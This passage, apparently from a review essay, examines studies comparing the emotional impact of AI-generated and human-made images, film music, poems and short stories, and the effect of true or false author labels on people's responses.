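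In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. They took 65 photographs with a predicted amygdala response close to zero and changed them step by step to raise the predicted response. They checked the results with a second predictor that had not guided the changes. The altered images came to contain many faces, often smiling or open-mouthed with visible teeth.

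The team scanned seven new people and analysed six, after excluding one who moved too much. The optimised images drew a stronger amygdala response than the photographs they started from, but showed no advantage over the 65 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000 (*p* = 0.87). The team had stopped each run slightly early to keep the images varied, so these were not quite the strongest images the method could make. With only six viewers, the study could also have missed a modest advantage.

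### From brain activity to feeling

Chen and colleagues report no ratings of how the viewers felt, and a stronger amygdala response alone does not show this. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, built a predictor of amygdala responses from scans of 20 people watching the romantic comedy *500 Days of Summer*, then applied it to standard emotional photographs. The predicted response was higher for very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures than for milder ones, and had no clear overall relation to arousal. It also rose with the amount of fine detail. An image that maximises the amygdala's response could therefore be very pleasant, very unpleasant or simply full of detail.

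Jang and Kragel's predictor was weak, with an average correlation of about 0.05 between predicted and measured amygdala activity, so these patterns may not hold for real amygdalas. They also generated images to activate the amygdala and its subregions, but tested them only on the predictors.

Generated images can also excite the brain for reasons unrelated to emotion. In the *NeuroVolve* experiment, generated images drew stronger responses than photographs in some visual areas, whether the team was trying to raise or lower the amygdala's response. Chen and colleagues suspect that bright colours and textures were the cause. Gu and colleagues suggest that their synthetic faces may have drawn more attention because they were unfamiliar. Gilbert and colleagues had a similar problem with their neutral AI images. To show that a stronger neural response means a stronger emotion, researchers would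 at least have to ask participants what they felt.

### Loops that use people's ratings

In *MindPilot*, the nearest thing to a live emotional loop, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to rate how each image made them feel, from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). A program used the ratings to estimate what each person would find more pleasant and steered the next images towards it. Over ten steps, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. For the one participant whose data Li and colleagues plot, the program's predictions correlated at 0.71 with the actual ratings.

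The rise is in the intended direction, but it is weak evidence. The participants knew the study's goals, which may have influenced their ratings, and the paper's main text describes no control run with images chosen at random. An average of 0.60 is also only mildly pleasant, and a good photograph of a puppy might have scored as high without any optimisation.

Most other work on emotional image generation tests whether an image conveys the intended emotion, not how strongly people feel it. For *AffectGAN*, an early example, Galanos, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021) asked 50 people which emotion each of 32 generated artworks elicited. The answers matched the intended emotion 68 per cent of the time for depression but only 36 per cent for happiness.

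Newer systems offer finer control. *EmotiCrafter* (2025) generates images to set levels of valence and arousal, and 20 students judged how well the results matched. *EmoFeedback²* (2025) trains a generator with rewards from another AI model, so that a request for higher valence can turn a grave face into a laughing one. *CogBlender* (2026) adds controls for memorability and for the viewer's sense of control. A program can also edit existing photographs to lower their predicted arousal, as in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025), where 56 people rated the edited photographs alongside the originals and greyscale copies.

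Few recent studies have optimised images for emotion and then tested them on people, and none shows that optimised images move people more than the best photographs do.

### The best of many

Selecting the strongest of many images could still have a large effect. If a generator's images vary in emotional strength along a bell curve, the strongest of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the strongest of 100 about 2.5, and the strongest of 1,000 about 3.2. These standard deviations are based on the spread among images, whereas the effect sizes for the picture library used the spread among individual ratings, so the two are not comparable.

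In practice, an image's true emotional strength can only be estimated with a score, such as a prediction or a few people's ratings. Some images score well by luck or for the wrong reasons. If the score's correlation with real feeling is *r*, the expected gain in feeling is *r* times the gain in score, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the expected gain. The last column of the table converts the halved gains into points on Behnke and colleagues' seven-point scale, assuming that images differ with a standard deviation of half a point. That figure is invented but plausible.

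| Images to choose from | Gain with a perfect score | Gain if *r* = 0.5 | Gain in points if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 SD | 0.8 SD | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 SD | 1.3 SD | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 SD | 1.6 SD | 0.8 |

Even with this mediocre score, the best of 1,000 images would gain more than 0.55 points, which was AI's largest advantage over photographs in the library and occurred for amusing images. Even if a study correctly finds that ordinary AI images are no more moving than photographs, an advertiser who tests a thousand of them may still find one that is more moving. The same reasoning applies to text models that developers train on users' approval.

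The returns diminish quickly. Choosing from 1,000 images instead of 100 takes ten times the work and adds only 0.7 standard deviations, even if the score predicts the response perfectly. A loop like Ponce's can do better because it builds each generation from the highest-scoring images of the last, which shifts the whole distribution upwards. But the images also become less like those any predictor was trained on, so its scores may correlate less with the response as they rise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exploit prediction errors in this way.

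People can also select photographs with high predicted responses. If those responses follow a bell curve, the top 65 of 72,000 photographs average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, slightly higher than the best of 1,000. That may be why the optimised images in the amygdala experiment beat the photographs they came from but not the best ones in the collection.

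## Film music composed by people and by AI

Two recent experiments compared music by human composers with the first track an AI generator produced. They didn't test the best of a thousand generated tracks, which might be unusually moving. In one of the experiments, *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* (Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025), 88 people watched short videos with either human or AI soundtracks. Viewers who heard AI music had wider pupils and reported more arousal. This suggests that AI music moves people more, but the skin measurements don't support that conclusion, and the AI music was also less familiar.

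### Finding a soundtrack for each video

The team took 14 clips of up to 23 seconds from the video site Vimeo, among them a wildlife documentary, a dark film trailer and an ice-cream advertisement, and removed the sound. In a pilot study, ten people watched the silent clips. They rated valence and arousal, chose the emotion that suited each clip best, and suggested keywords for the clip and its music. The team then found or generated three soundtracks for every clip:

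1. Human music: ChatGPT searched a database of 110 film-music excerpts for the one whose emotional ratings came closest to the clip's.
2. AI music from a detailed prompt: ChatGPT turned the pilot viewers' keywords into a prompt with musical instructions, and the generator Stable Audio made a track from it.
3. AI music from a simple prompt: ChatGPT received only the valence and arousal ratings and the most common emotion, and Stable Audio again made the track.

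Film composers wrote the human music for other films. The detailed prompts for the AI music described what was on the screen, and viewers thought the soundtracks made from them fitted the clips best. A composer who had seen the clips might have done even better, and the researchers plan to commission original scores for later studies.

Fišer and colleagues randomly assigned 29 viewers to hear only human music, 29 to hear only the detailed-prompt music and 30 to hear only the simple-prompt music. Each condition had 14 tracks. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026), a review of 18 listener studies, wrongly lists this experiment as one in which everybody heard all three kinds. The error matters because comparing each viewer with themselves would have cancelled out differences between people.

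### Pupils, skin and blinking

The table gives the averages from Fišer and colleagues, with the differences that they found statistically significant.

| Measure | Human music | AI, detailed prompt | AI, simple prompt | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 4.20 | 4.37 | 4.31 | Both AI versions above human |
| Skin impedance (thousand ohms) | 345 | 439 | 287 | Detailed above the other two |
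| Blinks per minute | 14.1 | 16.8 | 11.6 | Detailed above simple |
| Arousal (1–9) | 4.93 | 5.40 | 5.56 | Both AI versions above human |
| Valence (1–9) | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.48 | None |
| Fit with the video (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.76 | 3.43 | Detailed above the other two |
| Familiarity (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.13 | 3.00 | Human above both AI versions |

The pupil differences of 0.18 and 0.12 mm are surprisingly large. In *The impact of music and stretched time on pupillary responses*, adding music to slow-motion film scenes widened viewers' pupils by 0.12 mm on average. Taken at face value, these figures mean that changing the composer affected pupil size at least as much as adding music to a silent scene.

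The difference in pupil size could also plausibly be due to chance. Some people have larger pupils than others, and Fišer and colleagues compared raw diameters, not each viewer's change from a resting level. They also seem to have tested all 1,232 viewings as if each came from a different person, because their test statistics are far too large for 88 independent values that overlap this much. The published standard deviations for pupil size, around 6 mm, can't be right, since human pupils only range from about 2 to 8 mm. If the decimal point is misplaced and the true figure is about 0.6 mm, and if most of that variation is between people, a gap of 0.16 mm between two groups of 29 would not be unusual.

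The detailed-prompt group had the widest pupils but also the highest skin impedance. Arousal raises skin conductance and so lowers impedance, which makes this group the most aroused by pupil width and the least aroused by impedance. The simple-prompt group had the lowest impedance, but Fišer and colleagues report no significant difference between it and the human-music group. In a caption, the paper describes the detailed-prompt group as having the highest response on all three bodily measures. This is true of the raw numbers but misleading, because high impedance indicates a weak response.

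The blinking results are inconclusive. Neither AI group differed significantly from the human-music group, and researchers have linked frequent blinking to both aversion and relaxation.

### What the viewers reported

The arousal ratings favour AI more consistently, but the effect sizes are small, at about 0.21 for the detailed prompts and 0.29 for the simple ones. The ratings share one weakness with the pupil data, because a few people who tend to give high ratings could raise their group's average across all 14 clips.

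The valence ratings show no sign that AI music intensified both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The equal average scores can't rule this out, because some clips were pleasant and others grim, such as one of a girl covering facial bruises with makeup. Music that intensified every emotion would raise ratings for the pleasant clips and lower them for the grim ones, leaving the overall average unchanged. But it would also spread the ratings out, and the standard deviations for AI music (2.43 and 2.19) were similar to or lower than the 2.40 for human music.

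### Tempo and novelty

Fišer and colleagues matched the volume of the soundtracks to within one decibel, but they don't report matching tempo. Faster or denser music tends to be more arousing, and ChatGPT's instructions may have specified music that was faster or denser than the film composers' own. In that case, the difference came from the instructions, and a human composer could have produced the same effect by following them.

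Fišer and colleagues didn't match the music for novelty either, and viewers found the human music more familiar. Some may have known the excerpts from the original films, but the team didn't ask whether they recognised any. Others may just have recognised the conventions of film scoring. Unfamiliar music may also take more mental effort to process, which would widen pupils too, and the team suggests that this happened with the AI tracks. Wider pupils may therefore reflect this effort rather than emotion.

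Ten Cate and colleagues solved a similar problem with the gull chicks by showing every model equally often. A film music study could compare AI tracks with newly composed human ones of the same tempo, or play both until they were equally familiar. Until then, the Barcelona results are weak evidence that AI soundtracks are more arousing and no evidence that they are more moving.

### Calming and energising tracks

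The results of the second experiment favour human composers, at least on emotion. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026) asked 152 people to listen online to four one-minute instrumental tracks, two meant to be calming and two energising. For each kind, a composer at Myndstream, a wellness music company, and the AI music generator Suno each produced one track from the same written brief.

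Some participants saw true labels, some saw false ones that swapped human and AI, and some saw none and had to guess. For each pair of tracks, everyone chose the one they preferred and the one that better conveyed the intended emotion. Across all groups, participants judged the human track better at conveying the emotion in 58.9 per cent of answers and the AI track in 33.9 per cent. But they preferred the AI track slightly more often, in 51.2 per cent of answers compared with 43.1 per cent for the human track.

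MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* summarises this as a gap between feeling and stated preference. Both sides of the contrast are questionnaire answers, although the title suggests that the researchers measured bodily responses. So far they only plan to measure heart rate and skin conductance. The question about effectiveness doesn't quite measure feeling, because a listener can tell that a march is meant to be rousing without being roused.

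Participants also rated the strength of their own feelings after each track. The energising human track made them feel more "energetic, lively" than the AI one when the labels were true or absent, but not when they were false. For the calming pair, ratings of "relaxed, peaceful" did not differ significantly between the human and AI tracks in any labelling condition.

That pair could easily be unrepresentative. The experiment used only one human and one AI track for each mood, so any difference in the results might come from the particular pieces rather than from whether a composer or Suno made them. Myndstream also had a stake in the outcome. It supported the research with a gift, wrote the briefs, composed the human tracks and employed one of the two authors. The researchers did register their hypotheses before collecting data, which limits their freedom to pick favourable results afterwards.

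### Labels on the same music

Labels changed which track people preferred more than which one they thought effective. The table shows the percentages reported by Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri.

| Labels | Preferred the AI track, calming pair | Preferred the AI track, energising pair | Found human music more effective, both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 41% | 37% | 61% |
| False | 72% | 50% | 53% |
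| None | 69% | 39% | 63% |

People who believed that humans had composed the AI tracks preferred them more often than people who knew that AI had, though this result only just reached significance after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.047). The differences in judged effectiveness were not significant. Every participant was warned that the labels might be wrong, which may have weakened the effect.

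Without labels, only 13.7 per cent of people identified the calming tracks correctly, far fewer than would have by guessing, and 80.4 per cent took the human track for AI. This may be partly because the composer used digital instruments. Of the 34 people in this group who preferred the calming AI track, 32 thought a person had made it. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri suggest that people preferred music they believed to be human, but people may equally have decided which track they liked and then assumed it was the human one. The randomly assigned labels are better evidence because they shaped people's beliefs about who made each track before people chose the one they preferred.

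Studies that play identical recordings under different labels give mixed results. He and Sun describe one in which people liked piano performances less, and found them less emotional, when they thought an AI was playing, although their arousal barely changed. In another, pop songs evoked slightly more positive emotion when they had an AI label. Dunham, van Kleef and Stamkou found that people reported music to be less emotionally intense when they believed AI had made it. This belief also reduced activity in the parasympathetic nervous system, which calms the body. Labels can therefore affect bodily measures too, as well as responses to artworks and comforting messages.

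When researchers compare different human and AI pieces, the human music often does better. He and Sun report that 101 listeners judged human-composed Japanese pop more emotionally intense than AI-generated pop, even though they had trouble telling the two apart. In another study, 283 people identified the intended emotion more accurately in human pieces than in Suno's for ecstasy, rage and terror, but not significantly so for grief. As in the Barcelona experiment, the pieces differed in more than who made them. Still, these results make it harder to treat the wider pupils as a sign that AI music is generally more moving.

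### What people play

Figures from streaming services show little sign that people seek out AI music, as they might be expected to if it were a superstimulus. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days, but that they account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, Apple Music vice-president Oliver Schusser puts AI tracks at more than a third of deliveries to the service and less than 0.5 per cent of listening.

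Fraudsters use automated plays to collect royalties, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks on its service were fraudulent in 2025. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives a figure of 8 per cent for the whole catalogue. If the 85 per cent figure still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams, in line with Apple's figure.

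But listeners are not choosing freely between the two kinds of music. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) attributes the low share of streams to the company's measures. Spotify adopted a similar policy for fully AI-generated artists in August 2026, according to Stereogum. By October it had excluded 50 million tracks from recommendations, according to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026).

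The comparison with uploads is also unfair to AI. New AI tracks compete with decades of famous songs, and most new human tracks by unknown artists probably find few listeners too. If Deezer is right that the main purpose of uploading AI tracks is fraud, many uploaders also had little reason to make moving music. A better test would promote new human and AI tracks equally and count how often people returned to them.

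Some evidence suggests that people keep AI tracks without realising it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. But a single track was enough to be counted, and the previous service may have recommended it. Even regular plays would be weak evidence of emotion, since people often leave music on because it is easy to ignore.

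## Short stories and poems written by people and by language models

In blind comparisons of fiction and poetry, general readers often prefer the AI version. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) argues that this is because large language models (LLMs) produce kitsch, meaning work built for mass appeal through familiar emotions and easy form, such as garden gnomes and overly sentimental songs. If this is right, AI writing might be a superstimulus for sentiment, or it might just be a popular style that people invented long before computers.

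### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by famous poets with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. In one experiment, 230 people rated ten poems, five of each kind, without being told who wrote them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human*. The AI poems averaged 5.30 out of 7 for quality and the human poems 4.18. Readers judged the AI poems to be human work 61 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the human poems.

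Porter and Machery concluded that readers liked the AI poems because they were more straightforward. One AI poem, in the style of Lord Byron, describes a beautiful woman with eyes like stars and a broken heart. The human poets included Shakespeare, whose language is hard for many modern readers, so the study compared easy poems with difficult ones as much as it compared AI with people. Simple verse by a living songwriter would have been a fairer comparison. The computer scientist Ernest Davis dismissed the AI poems in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). His criticism could be right even though readers liked the poems, since people often enjoy banal things.

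The AI advantage does not appear in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), where readers gave largely similar ratings to haiku by people and by several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Because haiku are short, AI poems may gain less of an advantage from being easier to read. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers judged AI poems to be written by people about as often as they did human poems (52 and 54 per cent), but this test only measured guesses about authorship.

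### From next-word prediction to stock emotion

Klinge and colleagues take their criteria for kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch shows something that already moves people, such as children running on the grass. It uses a conventional style, so that everyone recognises the subject at once, and it adds nothing to what they already feel about it. The argument that language models produce such work has four steps:

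1. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for continuations that are common in human writing. Its prose therefore becomes competent but conventional.
2. The same training affects content. Broad emotions such as love and grief probably appear in the training text more often than any one complicated feeling, so the model tends towards these "stock emotions".
3. Preference training then pushes the model towards whatever raters like, which gives its writing mass appeal. Votes that reward a positive tone could add to this.
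4. The model has no inner life to express, so there is no artistic intention to pull the other way.

Klinge and colleagues use the hedonic fluency model to explain why people enjoy the result. This psychological theory holds that people like things more when they can process them more easily. Most of the evidence they cite for it comes from pictures and symbols, where people prefer familiar symbols, clear contours and typical examples of a category. A story with a familiar plot and plain language might please readers for the same reason, although following a plot is very different from recognising a shape.

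The second step is the weakest, because Klinge and colleagues do not count the emotions in any training data, and because a model predicts each word from its context, so an unusual prompt can make unusual writing likely. The fourth step is a philosophical claim that no reader survey could settle. Klinge and colleagues nevertheless call kitsch an almost necessary consequence of how developers train these models.

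### Ten prize-winning stories and their AI counterparts

For their experiment, Klinge and colleagues chose ten stories of about 500 words each from the winners of an online competition, making sure that some were kitschier than others. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, summarised the premise of each story in fewer than 20 words, then wrote a new story from the premise alone.

In one of the originals, a man drinks on a park bench and remembers screaming a girl's name in a playground. In GPT-4o's version, a father clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and resolves to honour her memory by changing himself. But the premise GPT-4o had extracted already contained the words "heartbreaking" and "tragic". A person writing from that premise might also have included a detail like the stuffed lion, but the experiment did not have anyone write from it.

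In a pilot study, 60 readers compared the stories without knowing who wrote them, and they called the AI story kitschier in 50.7 per cent of their votes. This near-even split is hard to interpret because the readers disagreed about what kitsch was. In the main study, 101 new readers therefore first chose one of four definitions and then applied it to about five pairs each. They also picked the story they enjoyed more. The last two columns of the table give the estimated chance that a reader enjoyed the AI story more, depending on which story that reader had called kitschier.

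| Chosen meaning of kitsch | Readers | Called the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed AI more, if human story kitschier | Enjoyed AI more, if AI story kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Readers called the AI story kitschier in 59.5 per cent of judgements, but this figure means little because it averages the answers to four different questions. If every reader had taken kitsch to mean bad art, they would probably have judged the human stories kitschier overall. An AI story can be both more sentimental and better made than the human story, and readers who define kitsch differently should then give opposite answers.

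The 85.1 per cent figure is much more informative, but it does not show that the AI stories moved readers more. The definition described a story that "tries to make you feel certain feelings", mostly positive or reassuring ones. Readers can notice the attempt without feeling anything, and nobody asked them how sad or hopeful they felt.

Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67 per cent of all choices, and in between about 60 and 72 per cent for each definition of kitsch. Klinge and colleagues suggest that people liked these stories because they were kitschy. The table gives some support to this, especially for kitsch defined as easy writing. Readers who chose that definition enjoyed the AI story more often by 28 percentage points when they called it the kitschier one. The difference was only about 14 points among readers who defined kitsch as emotional writing. Both comparisons are uncertain,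 because only about 25 votes in each group called the human story kitschier. Readers also answered the two questions together, so their enjoyment of a story may have affected how kitschy they called it.

The study used only ten pairs of stories, and the published confidence interval for enjoyment, 62.6 to 71.0 per cent, treats all 505 votes as independent, although readers of the same two stories are likely to agree. If the AI's share of votes varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, an invented but plausible figure, the interval for stories in general would run from about 56 to 78 per cent. That would still show a preference for the AI's stories, but the size of the preference would be much less certain.

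Klinge and colleagues consider GPT-4o representative of language models in general, but they used a version from August 2024, and newer models may write quite differently. GPT-4o had completed every stage of training, so the experiment cannot show whether next-word prediction or preference training made its stories sentimental. A competition jury had chosen the human stories and may have valued originality over easy enjoyment. Stories that won a popular vote might have done better with these readers.

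### General readers and expert readers

Other blind comparisons also tend to favour AI among general readers, often by a small margin. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes a study by Sears and Weisberg in which 1,682 people rated AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement. The study used only six stories, and readers saw true or false labels. Such labels can change ratings, although 254 readers in *Know Your Author* (2026) rated two short stories much the same whatever the label. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports a test that the fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran on his blog, in which 964 voters preferred four very short AI stories to four by established authors. In Farrell's *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (2026), 20 readers showed a modest preference for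 two GPT-4o stories over one by Alberto Moravia.

The largest comparison was a New York Times quiz of more than 86,000 readers, 54 per cent of whom preferred the AI text. As *Problems with AI prose* explains, Claude Opus 4.5 received each human passage and wrote its own version. The AI thus started from scenes and ideas that a successful author had already worked out. Readers split evenly on the literary fiction pair, which used an excerpt from *Blood Meridian*. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the critic Max Read calls the quiz "deeply defective" but grants that most people probably prefer AI prose.

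People with literary training respond differently from general readers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three AI models imitated 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages blind.

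GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first received the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. For each of 30 living authors, the team then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on that author's complete books. The table shows how often readers thought the AI passage was better written.

| AI passages | Expert readers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and samples | about 27% | about 57% |
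| After fine-tuning on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The first row comes from the published odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. These odds are inverses of each other, so dividing them squares the preference. The paper describes the experts' preference for human writing as up to eightfold, but the experts chose human passages a little less than three times as often as AI ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, give a higher figure for the same 28 experts' preference for human writing, 82.7 per cent, possibly because they counted the majority verdict on each pair. They also report that the experts became less confident in their own taste when they discovered that they had preferred AI writing.

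Fine-tuning weakens the strong form of the kitsch argument. A fine-tuned model is still trained to predict the next word, yet fine-tuning removed much of what experts disliked. Before fine-tuning, part of their aversion to recognisably AI-written passages was statistically linked to clichés, and afterwards this link almost disappeared. General readers also liked the fine-tuned passages more, so clichés can't have been the main attraction for them. Klinge and colleagues could reply that a skilful imitation of a famous author is still derivative, which meets one of their criteria. But whether a model writes conventional, sentimental prose depends on which books it learns from and what a user asks for.

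General readers also agreed very little about which passages were better. Their agreement score was 0.08 for the first set of passages, compared with 0.41 for experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly suggests that results in this field conflict because AI texts do well when their features match what a particular kind of reader likes.

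### Enjoying a story and being moved by it

Almost all these studies measured quality or preference. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing emotional experience. The researchers asked 100 German students and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to write stories "as entertaining as possible" on the same 100 topics. Another 380 people, who were not told about the AI until the end, each read one story and rated how far it had transported them. Transportation is a state of absorption that combines attention, mental images and feeling.

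ChatGPT's stories contained far more positive emotion words than the students' stories, at 5.5 against 3.6 per cent of the text (*d* = 1.06). Yet readers felt slightly less transported by ChatGPT's stories, rating them 4.65 out of 7 against 4.90 for the students' (*d* = 0.21). They found the two kinds equally enjoyable and thought-provoking. Readers felt more transported by stories with more personal pronouns, but not by those with more positive emotion words. The students wrote "I" and "me" far more often than ChatGPT did, and Appel and colleagues think this helped readers to share a character's point of view.

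The model is old, but the human writers were amateurs, which should have made them easy to beat. Stuff's *Your favorite story won't be written by AI* (2024) reports a similar result from three earlier experiments, in which more than 2,000 readers generally found human stories more transporting than ChatGPT's, however the stories were labeled.

Later research on AI stories suggests why they might please readers without gripping them. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) reports that relationships between characters in AI science fiction were more positive than in human stories and lacked drama. According to *Spoiler Alert* (2026), models that write without a detailed plan tend to resolve tension too early, though a more structured writing process can reduce the problem. Both studies analysed texts by computer, so they don't show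 how readers feel about these traits.

### A superstimulus or a popular style

Some kitsch resembles the striped rod that excited the gull chicks. Klinge and colleagues note that pictures of toddlers draw on a general human response to childlike features, and a writer can exaggerate those features as Tinbergen exaggerated the bill. A dead child's stuffed lion is a similarly dependable way to move readers. The 67 per cent preference for GPT-4o's stories is also close to the gull chicks' figure of about 70 per cent for the rod over the cardboard head.

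But the two percentages measure different things. The gull figure measures how often the chicks pecked, while the story figure comes from readers choosing between two stories, so a reader who barely preferred the AI story counted as much as one who was deeply moved by it. Many readers could have slightly preferred the AI story because it was pleasant and easy to read, even if it didn't provoke an unusually strong response.

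Sentimental writing is much older than AI. Munich art dealers were using the word "kitsch" around 1870, and language models learned their stock emotions from human authors. To count as a superstimulus, AI writing would have to move people more than romance novels, greeting-card verse and other professional work that aims for the same feelings. These experiments instead compared it with work by canonical poets, competition winners, literary imitators and students, so "popular style" describes their results better than "superstimulus". That style could still help someone influence readers, because people may be less inclined to question a text that is easy and agreeable.

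## Artworks and comforting messages with true and false author labels

Most readers in the fiction and poetry experiments didn't know which texts came from a machine. In other experiments, researchers told people, truly or falsely, who or what made a work, to measure how the label changed their responses to paintings, poems, sexual photographs, comforting messages and political arguments. Labels fairly reliably affect how much awe or comfort people feel, but have little or no effect on how persuaded they are, so labels may not protect people from manipulation.

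### How researchers swap the labels

In the full design, people see human or AI work labeled as either human or AI, so the label is false in two of the four conditions. Comparing human and AI work under the same label gives the effect of the work, and comparing the two labels on the same work gives the effect of the label. If all the labels were true, these two effects could not be separated.

In an early study, *Does an emotional connection to art really require a human artist?*, Demmer and colleagues (2023) showed 48 people abstract black-and-white images. Before each image, participants read a label saying that a computer or a person had made it, and the label was true half the time. Participants almost always reported some emotion, whichever label they had read. They reported stronger emotion for images made by a person, even when the label credited a computer.

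That result is now mainly of historical interest. The computer images came from a simple random procedure, although the paper's subtitle refers to AI. In the University of Vienna's *Study shows people experience emotions with computer-generated art* (2023), Demmer explains that the team deliberately avoided any algorithm trained on human pictures. The human artists were trying to convey emotion, so the experiment compared expressive drawings with random marks, and people could apparently feel the difference. An image generator trained on huge numbers of expressive human pictures might be much better at evoking emotion.

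Many later experiments vary only the label, using works that are all AI-made or all human-made. This measures the label's effect well, but it can't show whether AI or human works are more moving.

### Less awe from the same painting

In *Less "Awe"-some Art*, White and Ponce de Leon (2026) report five preregistered studies with 1,598 people. They propose that people feel less awe at a work when they believe AI made it and, as a result, feel less empathy for the people it depicts.

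In the first study that Petrova (2026) describes in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, visitors to two large art museums looked at paintings of suffering people, such as miners, garment workers and survivors of natural disasters. AI had generated all the pictures, but half of the visitors read that the artist was a man or woman called Jamie Kendricks. Those who read that the artist was an AI program reported less empathy. The second study found the same effect with paintings by real human artists, so the effect doesn't depend on the label helping people notice a flaw in AI pictures.

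The third study used poems about love, nature or family, and also measured awe. Readers who thought a computer had written the poem felt less awe, which statistically accounted for their lower empathy. In the fourth study, passers-by in an office lobby saw a painting of disaster survivors and could then give part of their payment to charity. Those who thought AI had made the painting were less likely to donate.

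The last study examined awe itself, which psychologists usually describe as a response to something vast that doesn't fit a person's existing ideas. A painting of tsunami survivors seemed less vast to people who believed it was AI-generated, and they felt less need to adjust their thinking to take it in. White's explanation, in Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed*, is that people stop looking for a deeper meaning in a picture when they think a machine made it.

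The label effect is convincing because the researchers assigned labels at random and found the effect in several settings. It is less certain that awe leads to empathy. Nobody randomly assigned people to feel awe, so the analysis shows only that people who reported less awe also reported less empathy. People who dislike AI art might rate it lower on every question. Dislike is a weaker explanation for the donations, but those could also have a cause other than awe. A human who painted a mining disaster may have met the miners, or at least cared about them, whereas people might assume that a machine invented the scene. They could then feel less for the survivors because the survivors seem less real.

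White and Ponce de Leon also go beyond their evidence when they suggest in their abstract that AI art might be less able than human art to inspire awe. The picture was identical in these experiments, and only people's belief about who made it changed. When Behnke and colleagues showed people AI images without labels, the awe-inspiring scenes slightly outperformed photographs. AI images may be good at producing awe as long as people aren't told where they came from.

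Other experiments found a label effect in the same direction. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (*Defending humankind*) ran four experiments with 1,708 people and found that the same artwork seemed less creative, and then inspired less awe, when it had an AI label. Petrova reports that people who believe only humans can be creative penalise AI art more, and He and Sun describe the same pattern among listeners in an experiment with labelled music.

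The size of the effect is less clear. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) combined 94 results on emotion and liking from 27 studies and found that responses to AI were slightly less favourable on average. The difference was moderate for judgements of meaning, such as how profound or skilful a work seemed. This fits White's explanation, since the label appears to affect what people think a picture means more than what they feel.

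Individual studies can give larger figures. In the 2025 eye-movement study *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, people who thought humans had made a set of artworks gave them an average score of 5.12, compared with 4.47 from those who credited AI. The first group also found the works more moving and more sincere. The difference of 0.65 points, with standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.97, implies a *d* of about 0.7, as does the published test statistic, so the paper's stated effect size of 0.22 must be a mistake. The 0.7 comes from averaged ratings, like the figure for attractive AI faces, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for single pictures.

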